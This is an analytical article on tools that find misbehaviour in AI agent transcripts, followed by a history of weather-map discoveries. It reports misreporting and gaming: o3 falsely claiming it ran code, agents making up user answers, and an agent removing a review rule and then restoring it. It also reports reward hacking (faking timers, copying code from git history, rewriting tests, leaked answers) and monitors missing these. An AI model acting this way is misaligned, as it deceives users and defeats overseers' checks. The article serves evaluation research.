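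Many of the descriptions concerned missing tools, so Meng and colleagues then asked which unavailable tools the agent had tried to use. Based on the answers, they installed eight programs, including one that reads information stored in image files, and six Python libraries. They also gave the agent network access. When they reran the benchmark, GPT-4o solved 78%.

Their summary attributes the increase to the added packages alone, but the second run also changed the network access. At least one puzzle required a download, so network access probably accounts for some of the 9.4-point increase. The second run is still good evidence that the original setup limited the agent's performance, and that evidence doesn't depend on Docent's analysis of the transcripts.

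Scout's pattern for "command not found" would probably have listed many of the same missing programs, and a similar pattern would have found the missing Python libraries. An experienced evaluator might try these searches early. Docent had the advantage of not requiring users to suspect missing software before they asked.

GPT-4o still failed 11 tasks on every attempt. Meng and colleagues investigated these by hand and found that four were broken. In one, the agent had to find the registered owner of an internet address, but the owner had changed since the task was written. For the other seven, they used a different part of Docent, which saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine so that a user can edit a message or add a hint and resume the run from that point. With these changes, the agent solved five of the seven, for example after a reminder to open a file named "hidden". A hint like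 this shows what the agent was missing, but solving a task with a hint is not evidence that the agent could solve it alone.

Docent can also answer very broad questions. When Meng and colleagues asked whether the agent ever did anything completely irrelevant to the task, they found ten cases in which GPT-4o got stuck and began to write gibberish, including one that referred to "chestnut facts". Nobody would have searched for that phrase, but the researchers still had to ask about irrelevant behavior. Hodoscope maps the actions of different agents, and its users don't have to start with such a question.

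### Time-outs, leaked answers and invented actions

Docent's users can also compare two models on the same tasks. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, when both ran in the same software on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents perform by typing commands. To find out why, Transluce selected tasks on which performance had dropped and had a language model compare the newer model's failed runs with the older model's successful ones.

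According to Transluce's entry on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. Transluce concluded that time-outs caused the newer model's lower score. The increase in time-outs, about 20 percentage points, was three times the difference in scores, so either many of those extra runs would have failed anyway or the newer model did better on the rest. Running both models with a longer limit would test the explanation directly.

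If the evaluation software recorded how each run ended, a table of those results would have shown the difference in time-outs just as clearly. Reading the transcripts was more useful for ruling out other explanations, such as worse code.

Meng and colleagues' work on Cybench, a harder set of security challenges, gives a better reason to have a language model read transcripts. They asked Docent to find unintended shortcuts and found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved one challenge by reading the answer in a configuration file accidentally left in the agent's environment. A text search for the answer would not have distinguished this run from a legitimate solution, because the answer appears in both. When the researchers removed the answer from the file's contents and resumed the run ten times, Claude failed every time. They also contacted Cybench's creators about the leak.

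The researchers ran a similar test on AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents help with harmful requests. An error message had shown Claude a file path containing the words "benchmark/harmful_tools", and Claude then refused to plagiarize a short story. After the researchers shortened the path to "tools", Claude no longer refused. This suggests that the refusal depended on a clue that Claude was being tested. But this was only one example, and a model's answers can vary from run to run, so repeated trials with each path would be stronger evidence.

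Docent had a smaller role in Transluce's study of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, where it helped researchers describe a problem they already knew about. In April 2025 Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. For example, it would say it had run code when it had no tool for doing so, then defend the claim when the user questioned it. The researchers noticed this behavior during testing, then built an automated investigator to provoke more cases and used Docent to help analyze the conversations. The false claims about running code were easy to confirm because the model had no tool for running it.

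### Coding agents in ordinary use

Evaluations are artificial, and agents sometimes recognize them. Transluce's 2026 study *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead used 8,600 sessions in which people were doing their own work. More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's staff.

The study measured overselling and evasion of monitoring. An agent oversells when it gives the user a better impression of its work than the evidence in the transcript supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. A case was severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live product.

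To write each rubric, the researchers gave Claude Fable a description of the behavior and some annotated transcripts, then revised its draft. They tried the rubric on 100 random sessions and rewrote it after checking the cases it marked as severe. Later they had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best argument against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. Claude Opus 5 was the judge and produced these rates:

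| Behavior | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case of overselling, a user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen calls. The agent made up an answer each time and saved a list of the user's "decisions". In a severe case of monitor evasion, an agent removed the rule that required someone to review its code, merged the code and then restored the rule.

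The rates depend heavily on whose sessions are in the sample. One user accounted for almost half the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Sessions with no checks can't contain evasion. According to the study, the rates also shouldn't be used to compare models, because people used different models for different tasks.

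The second model's objections could remove false alarms but could not recover severe cases that the judge had missed. Transluce compared the rubrics with a small set of human labels but does not report how often the two agreed. The transcript alone was not enough to check some verdicts. For example, agents often claimed that a failing test was unrelated to their changes but seldom verified this.

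A keyword search would find some monitor evasion. For example, it could find commands that include "--no-verify", which skips certain automatic checks, but someone would still have to read the conversation to learn whether the user had allowed it. Keywords can't reliably identify overselling, because a claim like "all tests pass" may be true or false depending on the session. A reader has to compare the claim with the test results, and a language model's clearest advantage over a keyword search is that it can make this comparison.

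### Finding reward hacking without a transcript reader

In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts with labels for behavior that can make an evaluation misleading. It includes 103 runs in which a model reward hacked without being prompted to. METR's staff found these mainly by investigating unusual scores and searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "patch". They also used language models for some automated classification, and people reviewed every case before including it.

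These methods need only a table of scores, a text search and a way to open the transcript. For example, a program that suddenly runs a thousand times faster is suspicious before anyone reads the code. So for reward hacking on tasks with numerical scores, the answer to the third of the four questions, whether a simpler method would have found the problem, is often yes.

However, the dataset can't show what these methods missed. No person reviewed 8,229 of the runs that METR presumes to be benign, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 mislabeled runs, more than all the unprompted examples that METR labeled, though many of these runs might involve something milder than reward hacking. A simple search is most likely to succeed when a behavior changes a score or tends to produce the same words. It would miss a shortcut that earns a normal score and is described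 innocently in the transcript.

Simpler methods are still needed alongside language models. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used other methods to find several obvious cases of reward hacking that its automated monitors had missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend running both keyword searches and language models, then reading the transcripts where the two disagree.

### How language-model readers go wrong

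In one of the misses that METR describes, an agent had to make a program run faster. It replaced the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real time, and called this a "performance trick" in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was monitoring the run, gave it a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

False alarms are also common. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain them. Even a fairly accurate reader produces many when the behavior is rare. If a share *b* of runs contains the behavior, and the reader flags a share *T* of those runs and a share *F* of the others, the share of its flags that are correct is

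$$\frac{bT}{bT + (1-b)F}$$

METR's best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking when it wrongly flagged 5% of benign runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained reward hacking, the monitor would flag 87 of them along with 495 benign runs, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. If 1,000 of the runs contained reward hacking, 66% of its flags would be correct. The same monitor can therefore seem much less reliable on a benchmark where reward hacking is rarer.

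Dubois and colleagues list several other errors. A language model may miss something in the middle of a long transcript, miscount events or describe content that isn't there. It may give higher grades to longer answers, or to answers from models similar to itself. When it grades on a scale, its scores often cluster at a few values. Most of their remedies are simple, such as dividing long transcripts into parts, asking for an explanation before the grade and requiring a reference to the relevant passage.

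References to transcript passages let people check the language model's judgments, but don't help them find cases it missed. To estimate how much it misses, someone has to read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag. CAISI's staff reviewed every case of successful cheating that they reported, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, warns that the tool may have missed others.

A reviewer also has reasons to stop opening the references. Checking each one takes time, and if the first fifty support the judgments, the fifty-first seems unlikely to be worth checking. A conclusion with a reference beside every sentence looks well supported even if no one has read the passages. The problem is worse when a coding agent does the whole analysis, because it also decides which runs to include and how to count them. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) says these agents can parse data incorrectly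 or choose misleading examples, and that the errors don't show in the final answer. Transluce says it developed a new format because looking for these errors in hundreds of lines of logs is tedious, but it does not measure how often people skip this work.

Some behavior can't be detected with any tool for reading individual transcripts. METR expects that a model could deliberately underperform by imitating a weaker model, and a single transcript might then look like a genuine failure. Comparing the model's results across many tasks might reveal more.

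### Analysis Plans

Transluce introduced Analysis Plans in Docent in June 2026. A plan is a short program, usually written by a coding agent, that records each step between the transcripts and the conclusion. Query steps select and combine data using a database language, without a language model. Reading steps send the selected data to a language model with a fixed prompt. Docent's web interface shows the query, prompt and results of every step.

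Transluce's *Analysis Plans* documentation gives a complete example with four steps:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A language model reads each one separately and summarizes the agent's mistakes in a sentence or two.
3. Another query collects the 100 summaries into one row of a table.
4. A larger language model reads that row and sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories.

Each row of a query's table becomes one request to a language model, so this plan makes 101 requests. The last model doesn't receive the transcripts, so an error in a summary from the second step will carry into the final categories. A reviewer can still trace a category back to the summaries and then to the runs.

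Transluce demonstrated the format on SWE-rebench, a benchmark for agents made up of recent programming problems from public projects. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a plan that selected 200 successful runs and had GPT-5.5 look for cheating in each one. Transluce says it took about 15 minutes to find instances of cheating. Readers can see from the first query that the plan considered only successful runs, so it would miss agents that tried to cheat and failed. A reader could easily overlook that choice in an ordinary written summary.

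A plan makes an analysis easier to check, but users may not check it. They can require Docent to wait for their approval before each reading step or let it approve every step automatically. Even when the prompt is visible, it may define cheating poorly, or the language model may misapply a good definition.

Rerunning a plan takes little computation because Docent saves the results and reuses them for any step that has not changed. This lets another researcher see exactly how the first one reached a conclusion. But getting a saved answer again is no evidence that the language model would give the same judgment twice. Changing the rubric or the model makes Docent run the step again, which is a better test of whether the conclusion depends on a particular rubric or model.

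## Maps that compare the behavior of agents

Hodoscope, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, maps everything that several groups of agents did and colors the places where one group differs from the others. A person reads a few actions from those places and decides whether anything is wrong. Reviewers don't have to specify a behavior to look for in advance, as they do with Docent or Inspect Scout. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) used the program to discover that agents were copying answers on a coding benchmark. They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a case of misbehavior, which few developers of visualization tools have done.

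### From transcripts to a map of differences

Hodoscope splits each transcript into actions. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, then summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. If an agent reads lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a web framework, the summary should be "Read a range of lines from a source file" and "For inspecting surrounding logic". It leaves out the file and project names so that actions of the same kind have similar summaries across files and projects.

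An embedding model converts each summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE places the vectors on a plane. Hodoscope temporarily adds slightly altered copies of actions from the smaller groups to keep the largest group from dominating the layout. Zhong and colleagues also tried PCA, UMAP and two other projection methods, but found the t-SNE clusters easiest to interpret.

The program then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. It replaces every action with a small, smooth hill and averages the hills. For a group *g* with *n* actions at positions *x*, the density at a point *p* is

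$$\hat{f}_g(p) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n_g} \frac{1}{2\pi h^2} \exp\left(-\frac{\|p - x_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where *h* sets the width of the hills. Dividing by *n* makes groups of different sizes comparable. With *K* groups, the density difference for group *g* is its own density minus the average density of the others:

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

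Suppose the map compares three models. At one point, the first model has a density of 0.30 and the others have 0.02 and 0.04. The first model's density is 0.27 above the average of the other two, so the area appears red when a user selects that model. At another point, all three models open files equally often and have a density of 0.50, so the difference is zero. The subtraction removes the routine work that fills most transcripts, and nobody has to list in advance what counts as routine.

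Hodoscope calculates these densities on the flat map, so t-SNE's distortions affect them. Comparing groups reduces this problem somewhat, because all the groups share one layout and t-SNE stretches or squeezes a region for all of them. But t-SNE can still place an unusual action among unrelated ones, where a reviewer is unlikely to notice it.

Users can click a point to read the original action, or ask for a list of actions to review. The list for a group starts with its most distinctive action. The program then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

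$$\text{score}_i = w_i \, d_i$$

The weight *w* depends on the density difference at the action's position. It is between 0.1 and 1 where the group is overrepresented and between 0 and 0.1 where it is underrepresented. The second factor, *d*, is the distance on the map to the nearest action already on the list, which keeps the list from filling with near-duplicates. An action with a weight of 0.9 that lies 0.2 from the nearest listed action scores 0.18. One with a weight of 0.3 at a distance of 1.5 scores 0.45, so it comes first.

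### Copied code in Commit0

*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that asks agents to rebuild Python libraries from a specification and a set of tests. It restricted web access to the original code so that agents could not copy it. But when OpenHands, a company that develops coding agents, ran Commit0 for its public leaderboard, each agent's working folder still contained the library's full history. An agent could run "git log" to list earlier versions, open one that contained the missing code and copy it.

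Zhong and colleagues mapped the leaderboard's transcripts from 15 models. MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had a distinctive cluster of commands for examining the history. The researchers opened some of these actions and saw the agent find the original code and copy it. They later wrote a rule for their experiments, under which 163 of the model's 940 actions (17.3%) exploited the history.

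Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, describes the repair. OpenHands changed its software to download each library without the earlier versions, then ran the benchmark again. The scores of five models fell:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Libraries lost | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 5 | 376 s | 1,404 s |
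| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2 | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 2 | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 2 | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2 | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The leaderboard almost certainly used 16 libraries. Its scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, and although Commit0 has 54 libraries, Zhao and colleagues also made a "lite" version with 16, which older OpenHands instructions use by default. On that basis, MiniMax-M2.5 went from completing 8 libraries to completing 3, and each of the other models completed 2 fewer.

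Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these drops, since a loss of two libraries is small. DeepSeek's model finished faster after the repair, which is odd if it had been saving time by copying. The evidence that MiniMax-M2.5 copied is much stronger, because the copying appears in its transcripts, its score fell by more than half, and its runtime almost quadrupled.

The inflated scores had already affected what OpenHands told its users. When OpenHands launched the leaderboard, it praised GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 for building software from scratch, the category that Commit0 measures.

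### Measuring the effort of a review

Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to look for two already documented kinds of cheating. One was on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The first evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had accidentally given it access to the projects' future versions, including the fixes it was supposed to write. The researchers compared about 4,000 of its actions with about 8,000 from four other models. A cluster of "git log" commands stood out, though it contained only 79 actions.

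The other comparison used ImpossibleBench, which gives agents tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. They found separate clusters for rewriting tests, adding code for special cases and keeping hidden counters that changed a function's output when a test called it again.

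They describe these rediscoveries as blind, but they did all the reviewing themselves, and two of the three had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. They report that each review took less than 10 minutes and required reading at most 12 actions, though someone without their experience might need longer.

Their main experiment did not depend on anyone's judgment. For each benchmark, they wrote a strict rule that identified clear cases of misbehavior, such as editing a test file. They then recorded how far down the review list the first such action appeared. They repeated this ten times, each time with a random half of the actions and a new t-SNE layout, and compared the full method with several alternatives:

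| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weights | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The results for random order follow from how common the misbehavior is. Suppose that *m* of *N* actions are misbehavior. In a random order, these *m* actions divide the remaining *N* − *m* into *m* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The average position of the first case is therefore

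$$\frac{N - m}{m + 1} + 1 = \frac{N + 1}{m + 1}$$

On ImpossibleBench, 297 of the 26,375 actions in the cheating group (1.1%) matched the rule. The formula gives 26,376 / 298, or about 89, which is close to the measured 91. It gives 5.7 for Commit0 and 30 for SWE-bench.

Hodoscope saves the most effort when misbehavior is uncommon. On Commit0, it reduced the number of actions the reviewer had to examine by only five. On ImpossibleBench, it reduced the number by 87, an improvement of about 23-fold.

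These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. The researchers counted only the list for the group they knew had misbehaved, whereas a reviewer who didn't know which of 15 models was cheating might have to start on all 15 lists. The count also stops when a bad action appears, which assumes the reviewer recognizes it, even though a single "git log" command can look innocent.

The experiment also tested the list, not the map. The documentation for *Hodoscope* says its developers find the interactive map more intuitive and effective than the list, but they have not measured this.

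### Which steps matter

Removing the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. Without it, the program favored whatever the group did most often. This was still enough to find the cheating on Commit0, where more than a sixth of the target model's actions exploited the history. On ImpossibleBench, routine work greatly outnumbered the cheating, and the first case of cheating fell from 4th to 62nd on average, with a standard deviation of 72 across repetitions.

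Spreading the selections across the map without considering density did worse than random order on all three benchmarks. This method tends to select isolated actions at the edges of clusters, many of which are unusual for unimportant reasons.

The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. When the program embedded the original text of each action instead, the first case fell from 3rd to 31st, slightly worse than random order, probably because actions from the same project contain the same names, so the map groups them by project instead of by what the agent was doing.

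But a summary can also leave out the evidence. Hodoscope prompts the language model not to describe the contents of a successful result. In the Cybench case that Docent's developers found, Claude read the answer in a configuration file. Hodoscope would probably summarize that action as reading a file and place it among thousands of harmless ones.

The summaries don't require a powerful model. With GPT-4o-mini and an embedding model also from 2024, the first case appeared between 2nd and 4th. Even with the default models, processing the 11,855 actions from SWE-bench cost only about $35.

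Zhong and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, a standard method for detecting outliers, to look for actions that did not fit the other groups' clusters. They used the right answers to choose its settings, which gave it an advantage, but it still did worse than Hodoscope on every benchmark. HDBSCAN can't distinguish a single odd action from a habit that one model repeats and the others lack.

### Would a simpler search have found the copying?

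The flaw in Commit0 is a good example of a discovery that can be credited to a tool. Zhong and colleagues report that the flaw was unknown before they saw the cluster. OpenHands then confirmed it without relying on the map and corrected the benchmark and the leaderboard.

A much simpler method would probably have found the trick. Jacob Kahn had reported the same trick on SWE-bench in September 2025, so an evaluator could have searched the Commit0 transcripts for "git log". A table of each model's most frequent commands would also have shown the difference, even to someone who had never heard of the trick. Someone reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have found an example after about six.

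The map got people to look at the transcripts. These were already public, as were runtimes showing that MiniMax-M2.5 finished unusually quickly, but nobody had noticed the flaw. With Hodoscope, the researchers also didn't have to decide whether to count commands, search for a phrase or investigate runtimes.

ImpossibleBench would be a harder test for a table of commands, because an agent uses the same editing tool to repair code and to rewrite a test. A search for edits to test files would find many of the cases, and Zhong and colleagues used such a search as their rule. But the search would miss the hidden counters, and someone would have to think of running it. The map had its clearest advantage in this case, although the cheating was already known.

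### When comparing groups fails

If every model cheats in the same way, the subtraction hides the cheating along with the routine work. Suppose a model has a density of 0.30 in a cluster of cheating actions. If none of the other models cheat, the difference between its density and their average is 0.30. If half of them cheat just as often, the difference is 0.15, and if all of them do, it is zero. The cluster still appears on the map, but nothing draws attention to it.

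Rare behavior is also easy to miss. If one agent does something dangerous once, that adds a single dot to the map, which may not form a visible cluster. For many safety problems, a single occurrence could matter more than a common bad behavior.

Without a second group for comparison, Hodoscope can only highlight dense areas, which worked well on two of the benchmarks but poorly on ImpossibleBench. Users can define groups in many ways, including by model, task or score. Comparing successful runs with failed ones might reveal a shortcut that every model uses, provided the shortcut usually leads to success, but a poor choice of groups can hide it.

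Many differences between agents are harmless. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compares agents using a fixed list of action types and measures how far each agent departs from the average. In its samples, executing code or commands made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's actions and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, although both systems repair software. Different workflows and tasks could explain the gap. Such a difference could appear as red as cheating on a Hodoscope map. The color also doesn't show statistical significance, so when users compare many models, some areas will stand out by chance.

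### Using the discoveries to instruct automated judges

Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which iQuest-Coder-V1 ran "git log" to find the fix. Claude called it "a routine investigation step", but flagged it when they described the exploit and asked again. This is one example, and looking at a project's history often is routine, so it is weak evidence of how often such judges fail, but it shows that a judge can miss a problem it could recognize with a better description.

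Examples from a map might supply that description. The researchers spent less than 10 minutes choosing six cheating actions from the ImpossibleBench map, then added them to a judge prompt that already included an instruction to look for cheating. They measured the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

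| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the two weakest judges but made the strongest one, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the share of cheating it caught fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest that it may have focused on the six examples and relied less on its own broader reasoning. They tested only one set of examples, so a different set might have done less harm.

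Switching to a better judge helped far more than adding examples to a weak one. Examples may still help with a kind of cheating that even strong judges fail to detect, such as the history lookup. ImpossibleBench did not test this because its prompt already included the rule that modifying tests was unacceptable.

### Later uses and similar tools

Little has been published about what others have found with Hodoscope. Neubig wrote in February 2026 that tools like it would become part of OpenHands' regular checks. A later leaderboard update by Michelini and Neubig in *The OpenHands Index* covers new models and their scores but mentions neither Hodoscope nor new flaws.

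Meerkat, a system from the University of Pennsylvania, also groups similar transcripts, but an AI agent, rather than a person, explores the groups. The user describes a violation in ordinary language, and the agent looks for transcripts that show it, alone or in combination. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) gives the example of someone who asks for encryption code in one conversation and a ransom note in another. A judge that reads each conversation separately could approve both.

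Meerkat also found cheating by people. The developers of the leading entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer version of the command-line benchmark, had supplied answers to the agent in instruction files. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of runs that mentioned those files with results from the next-best entry using the same model, the leading entry's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and it dropped to 14th place.

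On ImpossibleBench, Meerkat was consistently but modestly better than a judge that read transcripts one at a time. An agent that searched the transcripts without the groups often failed. Grouping similar behavior can therefore help even when nobody looks at a map. Unlike Hodoscope, however, Meerkat needs a description of the violation.

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compare whole models instead of actions. They collected 500 recorded runs from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and calculated how likely each of 100 models was to take each recorded action. Two models are close together on the map if they are likely to take the same actions in the same situations. Models that were close also tended to act alike when run on new tasks, even compared with models that had similar success rates.

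These positions predicted a model's success rate in ALFWorld with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from its size. On a set of web tasks, size was the better predictor. The map could help a Hodoscope user choose models to compare, but it does not identify misbehavior. Fujikawa and colleagues use t-SNE only to draw the map. They find each model's neighbors in the original data, so distortions in the layout do not affect their measurements.

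## Weather maps that led to discoveries

Long before computers could display the weather, meteorologists discovered patterns in it by drawing maps by hand. Three of these patterns, the anticyclone, the weather front and the microburst, are now textbook knowledge. Researchers have had time to learn which interpretations of these weather maps survived later tests, whereas most maps of neural networks and agents are only a few years old.

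### Galton and the anticyclone

In 1861 the English scientist Francis Galton asked weather stations, lighthouses and observatories across Europe to fill in the same form at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. every day in December. More than 300 observers took part, according to Friendly and Wainer's *Galton's gleam*. The form defined the conditions for each observation and the scales for seven variables, including air pressure, temperature and wind, so that readings from different countries could be compared.

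The coverage was uneven. In *Life of Francis Galton*, Pearson quotes Galton's complaint that he got nothing from Sweden and almost nothing from France. Most of the data came from Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria and Berlin.

Galton published the results in 1863 as *Meteorographica, or Methods of Mapping the Weather*. In the introduction, he divides mapping into two steps. The first is to write each observation at its place on a map, and the second is to draw the general results as a picture.

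He first made 93 maps, one for each time of observation. A U-shaped symbol at each station opened in the direction of the wind, and he filled it in according to the wind's strength. Shading showed cloud, rain and snow. The maps contained all the data, but Friendly and Wainer say this was far too much for anyone to see a general pattern.

Galton then drew simpler maps on a geographical grid, with black symbols where the pressure was below average and red symbols where it was above. Finally, he reduced each day to a panel of nine tiny maps. The rows showed pressure, wind with rain, and temperature, and the columns showed morning, afternoon and evening. The whole month fitted on two facing pages.

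By luck, the weather changed partway through, with low pressure until about mid-December and high pressure after that. Meteorologists already knew that winds in the northern hemisphere spiral inward and counterclockwise around an area of low pressure, a system called a cyclone. Galton's maps showed this pattern, but they also showed winds spiraling outward and clockwise from areas of high pressure, a system he named the anticyclone.

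He described both systems with one rule. If someone draws a line from the point of highest pressure to the point of lowest, the wind crosses it from the left. For example, if the highest pressure is in the west and the lowest is in the east, the wind between them comes from the north. Galton first supposed that the wind crossed the line at 45 degrees, but Pearson shows that Galton had changed this to roughly a right angle by the time he published the maps.

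The Earth's rotation deflects moving air in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, so the theory implied that both spirals would reverse south of the equator. Friendly and Wainer say that observations soon confirmed this, but they don't say who made them or where.

Galton plausibly lacked the hypothesis before he drew the maps. The historian Stephen Stigler, whom Friendly and Wainer quote, calls the discovery totally unexpected. In *Memories of My Life*, Galton recalls his "intense delight" when the cyclone passed and its exact opposite followed. However, someone who understood why air turns as it flows into an area of low pressure could have predicted that air flowing away from high pressure would turn the other way. Galton used this argument to explain the anticyclone, but there seems to be no record of whether he thought of it before or after he saw the pattern.

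Galton's own confirmation was partly circular because he appealed to the maps that had given him the idea. Those maps also covered only one month and too small an area. Galton acknowledged that none of them showed a whole region of high or low pressure, although each map was about 1,500 geographical miles wide. The southern hemisphere was a much better test because it required new observations and could have proved him wrong.

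The pattern would have been hard to find in a table. If 300 observers had completed every form, the table would have held about 195,000 numbers. More importantly, a spiral consists of wind directions at different places around a center, so a reader would have had to remember where every station was. But once Galton had his rule, he could have tested it without a map by calculating the angle between the wind at each station and the line from high to low pressure.

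Other meteorologists quickly adopted the word "anticyclone". On April 1, 1875, *The Times* of London printed a weather chart by Galton, which Friendly and Wainer consider the first modern weather map in a newspaper.

### The Bergen school and the polar front

The Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes wanted to forecast the weather by solving the equations that govern the motion of air. When he moved from Leipzig to Bergen in 1917, he lacked the resources for this, so he set up a practical forecasting service for farmers instead. He arranged to increase the number of observing stations in southern Norway nearly tenfold, according to Eliassen's *Jacob Aall Bonnevie Bjerknes*. Because of the First World War, the forecasters received no reports from Britain, France or the Atlantic. Their maps therefore covered a small area in unusual detail.

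Vilhelm's son Jacob, who was 20, began forecasting from these maps in the summer of 1918. He already knew what he might find, because in Leipzig he had taken over a study of convergence lines, where winds from two sides meet, after the student who began it died at Verdun. He had found that these lines could be thousands of kilometers long, tended to drift east and brought clouds and rain.

In *On the Structure of Moving Cyclones*, Bjerknes (1919) explains that the stations on ordinary weather maps were hundreds of kilometers apart, too far apart to apply the equations directly. He combined the new Norwegian maps with detailed records from archives in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, and compared the maps with what he saw in the sky. The winds in a cyclone form a roughly regular spiral, but the additional stations revealed departures from it. Every moving cyclone he examined had two conspicuous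 convergence lines.

One line, which he called the steering line, ran from the front of the cyclone into its center and pointed in the direction the center was moving. The other, the squall line, came in from the right rear. A wedge of warm air lay between them, with colder air around the rest of the center. Meteorologists now call these lines the warm front and the cold front.

The maps showed mainly what happened at the ground, and Bjerknes needed theory to extend the model upward. Where more air flows into an area near the ground than flows out, some of it has to rise, so he could estimate vertical motion from the horizontal winds. For the shape of the boundary between warm and cold air, he used a formula by the Austrian meteorologist Max Margules. In a simplified modern form, it is

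$$\tan \alpha \approx \frac{f\,T\,\Delta v}{g\,\Delta T}$$

Here α is the angle between the boundary and the ground, *T* is the average temperature in kelvins, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Δ*v* is the difference between the two winds along the boundary, and Δ*T* is the temperature difference across it. The factor *f* represents the effect of the Earth's rotation and is about 0.000126 per second at Bergen's latitude. With an average temperature of 280 kelvins, a wind difference of 14 meters per second and a temperature difference of 5 degrees, the slope is about 0.01, so the boundary rises only 1 meter for every 100 meters of horizontal distance.

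Bjerknes used this slope of 1 in 100 in his own example. Warm air climbing over the cold air is 500 meters up at 50 kilometers ahead of the steering line, and 2,000 meters up at 200 kilometers. Clouds at those heights can drop rain through the cold air below. A steering line 500 kilometers long could therefore produce rain over 100,000 square kilometers where the air at the ground is still cold.

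Margules had also proposed that storms get their energy from masses of warm and cold air lying side by side, as the cold air sinks and spreads beneath the warm air. Bjerknes said his results largely verified Margules's views. The squall line was well known too. The maps' main contribution was to show how these parts fitted together around the center of a cyclone.

Average temperatures had misled earlier researchers about this arrangement. The American meteorologist William Ferrel had proposed that warm air rises in the core of a cyclone. Critics objected that the air around the center was cold on average, and some concluded that the rising air must be cold. Bjerknes pointed out that both sides had assumed a symmetrical cyclone. If a quarter of the area around the center is 4 degrees warmer than normal and the rest is 2 degrees colder, the average is half a degree colder than normal despite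 the large warm sector. A table that grouped temperatures by direction as well as distance from the center would have revealed this sector, but a researcher would have needed a reason to group them that way.

Others in Bergen soon extended the model. Halvor Solberg reexamined old maps of the Atlantic that included many ship reports. He found evidence of the polar front, a long, wavy boundary across most of the ocean on which new cyclones formed as growing waves. Tor Bergeron found that a cyclone's cold front later overtakes its warm front and lifts the warm air off the ground.

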